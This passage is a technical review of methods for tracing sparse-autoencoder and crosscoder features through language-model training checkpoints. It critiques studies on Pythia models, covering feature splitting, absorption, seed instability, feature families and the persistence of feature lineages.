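A crosscoder computes a single activation for each feature and token, shared by all checkpoints. In the version used by Ge and colleagues, a threshold can switch a feature off at checkpoints where its decoder norm is small, but its activation on a given text is the same at every checkpoint where it is on. A feature's strength and direction can therefore change during training, while the text it responds to stays essentially fixed. This makes the feature's meaning stable by design, whereas Xu and colleagues had to check for stability by reading.

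If a dictionary feature keeps the same meaning across checkpoints, a real change of meaning has to show up in another way, such as the appearance of new features. Cammarata's "iy" neuron, for example, has one continuous history, although it took on related meanings over time. A crosscoder might well represent it as an early feature followed by later ones, and a researcher would then record the births of several separate features when the network had actually extended a single function.

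Ge and colleagues found a concept that seemed to be split across several features during training. Three features of their largest crosscoder responded to long passages with repeated text and had similar directions, but each existed only during its own stretch of training, appearing and vanishing abruptly. At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one feature of this kind was active. Dictionaries ranged from 6,144 to 98,304 features, and larger ones had more features of this kind, so the number of times the concept seemed to emerge depended on the dictionary's size. The researchers report that this splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active often, and suggest that the concept's activation pattern changed slightly as training refined it.

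They also considered the opposite error, in which one index joins unrelated features from different checkpoints. This would worsen the crosscoder's reconstructions, because activations meant for one feature would add noise to the reconstruction of the other. It would also make the features hard to interpret, and they did not observe such features. The argument works well for concepts that occur in different texts, but less well for two functions that are active on nearly the same tokens.

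### When a feature becomes important to the output

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not whether the network uses it, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured each feature's effect on grammatical choices, mainly subject-verb agreement. They studied three models with about 1 billion parameters each and chose checkpoints where accuracy or the similarity between activations changed markedly.

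| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at the first checkpoint to above 90% at the third. Researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer, using three checkpoints at a time, and repeated the comparison with pairs of checkpoints. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones usually raised its loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints.

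Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the correct one. A feature's indirect effect at checkpoint $t$, written $\mathrm{IE}_t$, is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero, which Bayazit and colleagues estimate from gradients. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_t = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_t|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_s|}$$

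If removing a feature raises $m$ by 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.5 at the second and 0.4 at the third, its RelIE is $(0.1, 0.5, 0.4)$. Bayazit and colleagues calculated RelIE for the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Some examples from Pythia-1B follow.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
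| The word-piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that models move from features for particular tokens or languages to more general ones. The first and third rows fit this, since a feature for a word-piece that ends some plurals is replaced by one for plural nouns as a category. The conclusion also agrees with the findings of Ge and colleagues, who found a turning point at step 1,000. That step corresponds to about 2 billion tokens, which falls between the first two columns.

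The second row is harder to interpret. The model may have stopped using the feature for "man" and later resumed. Or another feature could have covered the same word-piece at 4 billion tokens, as with the three features for repeated text. The RelIE of a single feature would not show this.

RelIE has two further weaknesses. It ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at each. It is also affected by errors in the decoder norms. If the penalty has pushed a feature's norm to zero at an early checkpoint, setting its activation to zero there removes nothing, so its measured effect is zero whether or not the network was using the concept. This shrinkage is strongest with the basic penalty, which Bayazit and colleagues used. Measuring the effect of a direction found by a probe at the early checkpoint would help rule out this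 error.

### A dictionary for the output weights

The third method applies a crosscoder to weights. A language model's last step scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector and that token's row in the unembedding matrix. In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues fitted a single sparse dictionary to all the rows at 32 checkpoints. Each row keeps its identity through training because it belongs to a fixed token. The method also needs no sample of text.

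On Pythia-160M they compared this dictionary with SAEs trained on single checkpoints. All the dictionaries in this table have 8,192 features.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Active features per row |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 32 checkpoints | 0.776 | 204 (2.5%) |
| 32 separate SAEs | 0.729–0.824 | 925–1,150 (11–14%) |
| SAE for the final checkpoint | 0.793 | 1,088 (13%) |

The SAE for the final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones, so the finished model's features describe its early checkpoints poorly. The separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, all worked, but they were four to six times as dense and their features had no common index across checkpoints. A wider dictionary of 24,576 features, shared by all checkpoints, explained 0.920 of the variance with about 287 active features per row.

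The difference in density may partly reflect how He and colleagues trained the SAEs. They used a much weaker sparsity penalty for the final checkpoint's SAE (0.05 instead of 0.3) and trained the separate SAEs for a third as many passes over the data. In the activations that Ge and colleagues studied, separate SAEs and the crosscoder had similar numbers of active features. The clear advantage of the shared dictionary is that each feature keeps the same index across checkpoints.

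To check that the dictionary had not just memorised its 32 checkpoints, He and colleagues tested it on eight others, using weights interpolated from the neighbouring checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, the explained variance stayed within 0.011 of the ceiling set from the fitted checkpoints. But all eight were from step 10,000 or later, so the test did not cover the period of fastest change.

### Which results survive a change of settings

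In all three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, within about the first 1% of training. Of 21 dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and seeds, 20 gave this window and the other gave the next one. In the raw weights, measured without a dictionary, the largest change came slightly earlier, at step 256 or 512. The timing therefore does not seem to be an artefact of the method. It is also close to the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers.

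This early change can distort estimates of when abilities appear. For "The keys to the cabinet", a final-layer vector from Pythia-1B at step 1,000 favoured the wrong verb, "is", when decoded with that checkpoint's own unembedding, but favoured "are" when decoded with the final one. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. RelIE also depends on the unembedding, so a feature could score low at the first Pythia checkpoint in the RelIE examples (1 billion tokens, or about step 500) because the output weights did not yet translate it into the right word.

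The features' histories are much less robust than the date. He and colleagues used decoder norms to sort features into those that persisted throughout training, faded early or emerged late. With 8,192 features on Pythia-160M, raising the sparsity weight from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the persistent share from 1.2% to 82.7%, although the network was the same. In the earlier example with strengths of 0.2 and 1, a stronger penalty made a shared feature look specific to one checkpoint. Here a stronger penalty came with a larger share of persistent features, so the penalty can bias the results in either direction.

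The results also depend on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features faded early. When He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the figure was 0.02%. Leaving out the earliest checkpoints changed which features the dictionary learned. The later start of the curves alone doesn't explain the drop, because the figure was still 25% when the main dictionary's curves were cut off at step 256.

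He and colleagues therefore treat the shares as qualitative. Changing the random seed shifted them by only about one percentage point, so repeating a fit with the same settings would not have revealed the problem. A claim that a particular feature appeared or disappeared at some checkpoint needs a stricter test, in which the same history is found in dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and selections of checkpoints. Each dictionary has its own numbering, so the researcher still has to match features between dictionaries for this test, even though each one uses a shared index across checkpoints.

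## Matching features afterwards and grouping them into families

Researchers can also train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, using the same methods as for neurons. This prevents a feature from appearing to persist merely because of a warm start or a shared index, but a feature may lack a match only because the two SAEs differ.

### Why one feature can be too small a unit

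The size of an SAE's dictionary partly determines how finely it divides a concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the feed-forward activations of a one-layer language model. In the SAE with 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a format that writes computer data as letters and digits. Three features did so in the SAE with 4,096, and many more in the SAE with 16,384. The three features in the 4,096-feature SAE together covered about the same tokens as the single one. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a common test, which counts a feature as split if a classifier recognizes a word's first letter clearly better when given one more feature.

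The network was the same each time. Studies of training usually keep the dictionary size fixed, but an SAE may still use more features for a concept as that concept accounts for more of the variation in the activations. One feature would then seem to disappear and three new ones to appear, although the network had only strengthened a concept it already represented.

A narrow feature can also take over some of a broad feature's cases, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls absorption. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not respond to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablation showed that this feature also supplied the information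 that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1 on the word "short", for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The SAE's loss is therefore lower if the broad feature switches off on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. If absorption begins between two checkpoints, the broad feature stops activating on some words even though the network still represents their first letter.

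Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. The overlap increased when the SAEs were trained for longer and decreased when they had more features.

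Features that fail to recur are not simply noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them did little damage. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable features, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

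As a group, however, the unstable features of one SAE spanned much the same subspace as those of another. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so that neither axis in one has a counterpart in the other. This is a good reason to follow groups of features, at least where single features don't recur.

### Ways to form a family

A feature family is a group of related features treated as one unit, such as a broad feature and the narrower ones that fire in some of the same contexts. The idea is older than SAEs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the neurons of InceptionV1 into families such as curve detectors, in which each neuron responds to a similar curve at a different angle. Researchers have also grouped neurons by factorising a layer's activations, which means approximating them with a few fixed combinations of neurons that tend to be active together. Studies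 of training have seldom used such groups. Nandan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work on universal neurons, which correlated single neurons rather than families.

One way to find families of features is to look for nested firing patterns. If $T_u$ is the set of tokens on which a broad feature fires and $T_v$ the set for a narrower one, the share of the narrower feature's tokens that the broad one covers is

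$$s(u, v) = \frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_v|}$$

A value of 1 means that the narrower feature fires only where the broad one does.

Features can also be grouped by co-activation. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) counts how often each pair of features is active together, adjusts for how often each is active, and links the pairs above a threshold. In the families it describes, the narrower features fire with the broad one but rarely with each other. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measures co-activation with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables.

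The two measures can rank pairs differently. Suppose a broad feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens and a narrower one fires on 20 of those 100. The nesting is perfect, with $s = 1$, but phi is only 0.45 because the broad feature usually fires without the narrower one. If the narrower feature then absorbs those 20 tokens, the broad one fires only on the other 80, $s$ drops to 0 and phi to about zero, and neither measure detects the relationship between the features.

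Comparing decoder directions can help here, because an absorbing feature's direction contains part of the broad feature's direction. In the idealised case above, their cosine similarity is 0.71. But in the Gemma SAE, the "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S". It still contributed enough of that direction because it activated about five times as strongly as the broad feature. A high similarity threshold would have missed this relationship too.

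Levinson describes a more flexible way to use directions, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. They trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. In one example, a feature for Einstein broke down into components for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Features that share a component could form a family, but the Einstein feature would then belong to three families.

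Bricken and colleagues found a similar problem when they linked the features of smaller and larger dictionaries. Features both split and merged from one size to the next, so the links did not form a tree. The researchers chose the threshold for a link partly to keep the graph small enough to draw, and a different threshold would have given different families.

The last option is to group features whose trajectories have a similar shape. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability From Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, group input positions this way in models that predict which molecular fragments an immune cell recognises. They record the importance of each position at every checkpoint, scale each trajectory so that its values sum to 1, and cluster the trajectories. The same procedure would work for features. It would show which features develop together, but not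 whether they have related meanings. Many of the features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia began to form around step 1,000 and could end up in one cluster for that reason alone.

### An exchange that leaves the total unchanged

A made-up example shows how a family can be stable when its members are not. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains 900 tokens from base64 strings. They come in equal numbers from emails, web pages and program code, and within each source a third are capital letters, a third small letters and a third digits. Three features cover these 900 tokens at both checkpoints, but the way the tokens are divided among the features differs between the checkpoints.

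| Feature | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base64 in emails | Capital letters in base64 | 100 of 300 |
| 2 | Base64 on web pages | Small letters in base64 | 100 of 300 |
| 3 | Base64 in program code | Digits in base64 | 100 of 300 |

Each feature has lost two thirds of its tokens and gained the same number from the other two. If each feature has the same activation whenever it fires, the correlation between any early feature and any late one is about 0.33. Under a rule that requires 0.5, none of them match, so they count as three deaths and three births. The family covers the same 900 tokens, or 0.9% of the sample, at both checkpoints.

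The total stays constant even though the features change in a way that may matter for the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues found that their feature for digits in base64 made another digit less likely as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. In the example, only a network with the late features would have a separate unit for this rule, so someone who followed only the family's coverage would not notice that the network had learned it.

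Alternatively, the network may have represented both the source and the kind of character at both checkpoints, and the two SAEs may have divided the same subspace differently. Training a second SAE on the early checkpoint with a new seed could show whether the late division was already possible. A linear probe for digits at that checkpoint would show whether the information was already there.

Coverage also doesn't measure how strong the activations are, so their strength could halve without changing the total. A researcher who records only the number of tokens would also miss a change in which the family stops activating on 100 base64 tokens and starts activating on 100 unrelated ones. So it is worth recording which tokens the family covers and the effect of removing it, as well as its size.

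### Lineages in two Pythia models

The most ambitious attempt to follow features this way is *Features have life history. And we should care* by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026). They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained a separate SAE on the residual stream of each of four layers. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the stream has coordinates, or 49,152 in the smaller model, and exactly 32 of them can be active on any one token.

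Stecher and colleagues then recorded every feature's activations on 20,000 tokens and matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints, accepting a pair only if the correlation between their activations was at least 0.5. A lineage is a chain of such matches. They call a lineage persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and they found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. They call these features carriers, a term unrelated to Wilam's carrier sets, which consist of neurons rather than dictionary features.

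By step 1,000, 73% of the persistent features in Pythia-160M and 59% in the larger model were already present. To find families, the researchers linked a broad feature to a narrower one if the broad one fired on a large enough share of the narrower one's tokens. At step 1,000, families that started from the persistent features included 31% of all active features in Pythia-160M. By the end of training, they included 64% in Pythia-160M and 53% in the larger model.

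To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once across the four layers and measured how much the loss rose. They did the same with two comparison groups. The first was made up of less persistent features from the same layers that contained a similar number of narrower features. The second was made up of "leaves", features that contain no others, matched to the persistent features by layer and firing rate. All increases in loss are in nats, relative to the model with SAE reconstructions.

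| Features removed | Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | -0.01 (-0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

They conclude that a small set of features is largely fixed in the first 1% of training, and that the rest of the network then develops around it. Removing single features did not reveal this, because the average effect per activation was about the same for broad and narrow features.

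### What the removal costs support

The result for Pythia-410M is stronger. Removing the persistent features harms the model more than three times as much as removing the less persistent ones and about twice as much as removing the leaves, and the intervals are far apart. Stecher and colleagues also report that the gap between persistent and less persistent features appeared in every replication with another seed. But they matched the less persistent group by layer and position in the hierarchy, not by firing rate. If the persistent features fire more often, removing them changes more tokens, and some of the gap would be due to firing rate rather than persistence.

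In Pythia-160M, the intervals for persistent and less persistent features overlap between 0.51 and 0.90. The difference could still be real, but establishing it would require an interval for the difference itself. The paper also reports that persistent features carry about 91 times the load of leaves. This ratio has no useful meaning, because the estimated harm from removing leaves is slightly negative and its interval includes zero.

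Stecher and colleagues used the leaves of the hierarchy as a baseline, expecting that removing them would have almost no effect. In Pythia-410M, however, removing them raised the loss by 0.24 nats, compared with 0.14 for the less persistent features higher in the hierarchy. So containing many narrower features does not by itself make a feature important.

An appendix divides the 51 persistent features of Pythia-160M by how well a language model could describe them. Removing the 32 with a clear description raised the loss by 0.001 nats, with an interval from -0.31 to 0.17. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats. Many of those 19 respond to replacement characters for broken text or to fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Stecher and colleagues argue that the overall result holds even without the byte-level features, but these figures are evidence against this. In the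 smaller model, nearly all the measured importance comes from features that might persist only because they respond to unusual tokens, which stay the same throughout training.

The last layer of Pythia-160M, layer 11, further complicates the comparison. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss kept falling. The study attributes this drop to a change in the shape of the activations that its SAEs could not represent. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with their SAE reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with a constant average. If the baseline for Pythia-160M included this reconstruction, the model was already badly damaged before the removals, which may be why the intervals are so wide.

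The collapse also explains why the families' share of active features in Pythia-160M rose from 45% to 62% between the same two checkpoints. The number of features in families rose only from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total number of active features fell by 820.

### How the method selects persistent features

The SAEs' short training is a weakness. Stecher and colleagues trained each one for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 tokens, a total of 256,000 tokens, though an appendix gives 128,000. Xu and colleagues used 300 million tokens for their first SAE. SAEs trained from different seeds overlap more as training continues, so many features may fail to match only because the SAEs had not converged.

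How much this matters is easy to underestimate. Suppose the network did not change at all and each feature had a 42% chance of finding a match in the next SAE, as in the comparison by Paulo and Belrose. If these chances were independent, only

$$0.42^5 \approx 1.3\%$$

of the features at step 1,000 would form a lineage through all five later checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 did so and counted as persistent, which is 1.2%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the matching rules differ and some features recur far more reliably than others. Still, it shows that most lineages could break without any change in the network. Training two SAEs at the same checkpoint and counting the missing matches would measure this noise directly, as Wilam did by drawing his prompts twice.

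Chains of matches can also hide change. If a feature correlates at 0.5 with its match at the next checkpoint, and that match correlates at 0.5 with the one after it, the first and third can have any correlation from -0.5 to 1. The first and last features in a lineage may therefore have little in common. However, Stecher and colleagues report that the persistent features' activations at step 1,000 already correlated well with those at the end of training, which largely answers this concern for the features they selected.

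Their rule counts a feature as active only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which favours broad features. The average feature in a dictionary of this size fires on $32/49{,}152 \approx 0.07\%$. At the end of training, only 2,408 of the 196,608 features in Pythia-160M's four SAEs met this threshold. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, even the stable features fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average. The rule could therefore exclude a feature for a rare concept even if the feature persisted throughout training.

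Requiring a feature to appear in four of the six checkpoints has a similar effect on the dates, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't meet the requirement. Stecher and colleagues also tried stricter requirements and take the results as confirmation that the features form early. When they required all six checkpoints, 100% of the persistent features were present by step 1,000, but this was guaranteed because step 1,000 is one of the six.

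Dividing by the number of steps also exaggerates the slowdown in this study, as it did in Wilam's data. The study reports that features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. But the gaps between checkpoints range from 1,000 to 40,000 steps, so the per-step rate would fall 40-fold even if every gap had the same number of unmatched features. Some slowdown remains, because births in Pythia-160M, counted by the tokens on which new features fire, fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the next phase.

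The count of about 50 is uncertain. Stecher and colleagues report that, of the quarter of features in Pythia-160M with the most varied firing patterns at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end. That would be about 340 lineages, all of which should count as persistent by the stated definition. Two further criteria appear in the caption of an appendix table. A persistent feature must contain many narrower ones, and its decoder direction must sharpen steadily during training. If these criteria reduced several hundred features to 51, the scaffold is small partly because of how its features were selected.

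The paper also changes its definition of the hierarchy. The main text defines the "containment index" as the share of one feature's tokens on which another also fires, so it can't exceed 1. The appendices use the same name for the number of narrower features that a feature contains, and one feature has an index of 243. Another formula measures how much more often two features fire together than chance predicts. It divides $s(u, v)$ by the firing rates of both features, but it should divide only by the rate of the broad one. As printed, two independent features would score 100 if the narrower one fires on 1% of tokens, far above the required 2. This may be a misprint, and the study has a separate threshold to limit chance links, but the families need checking against the code.

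### Early firing patterns and late directions

Stecher and colleagues also find that the persistent features' firing patterns settled early while their decoder directions kept turning. This contrast is partly a result of how they selected the features, because a lineage requires similar firing patterns but not similar directions. The finding still agrees with the results of Xu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues.

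To test whether the later turning matters, the researchers took the final model and gave each persistent feature its decoder direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features did. They infer that most of the features' importance comes from how their directions were later adjusted. But an unsuitable direction adds a wrong vector to the residual stream as well as failing to supply the right information. Substituting random directions of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from that disturbance.

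A simple classifier could partly predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, it ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. It was less useful for picking out individual features, because persistent ones are so rare. In Pythia-160M, only 4 of the 37 features it ranked highest were among the 37 that persisted, which is still nine times as many as chance would give.

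### Features in untrained networks

About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, before training. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training partly amplifies structure already present in the random weights. This is possible, but the structure might instead come from the text.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with the same sparsity and relative dictionary size on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the released networks from step 0 and with copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features from text that activated them, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated each feature.

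In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores overlapped across the layers. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input embeddings with fresh random vectors at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell nearly to chance. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike those of trained networks, did not become more abstract in later layers.

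The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models, so the result applies less strongly to the two small models that Stecher and colleagues studied. Still, a clear description of a feature at step 0 is not evidence that the feature reflects more than the input text. A feature "born" there may only record that a certain token occurs. Tracing an unbroken lineage from that feature can then give little information about when the network began to use the token in a new way.

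One could check this by matching SAEs from two untrained copies of Pythia-160M with different random weights. Any features that match must come from the text or the architecture, since the two networks share no learned structure. Lineages that begin with such features should count as early only if the network also began using them early, for instance if removing them already raised the loss at step 1,000.
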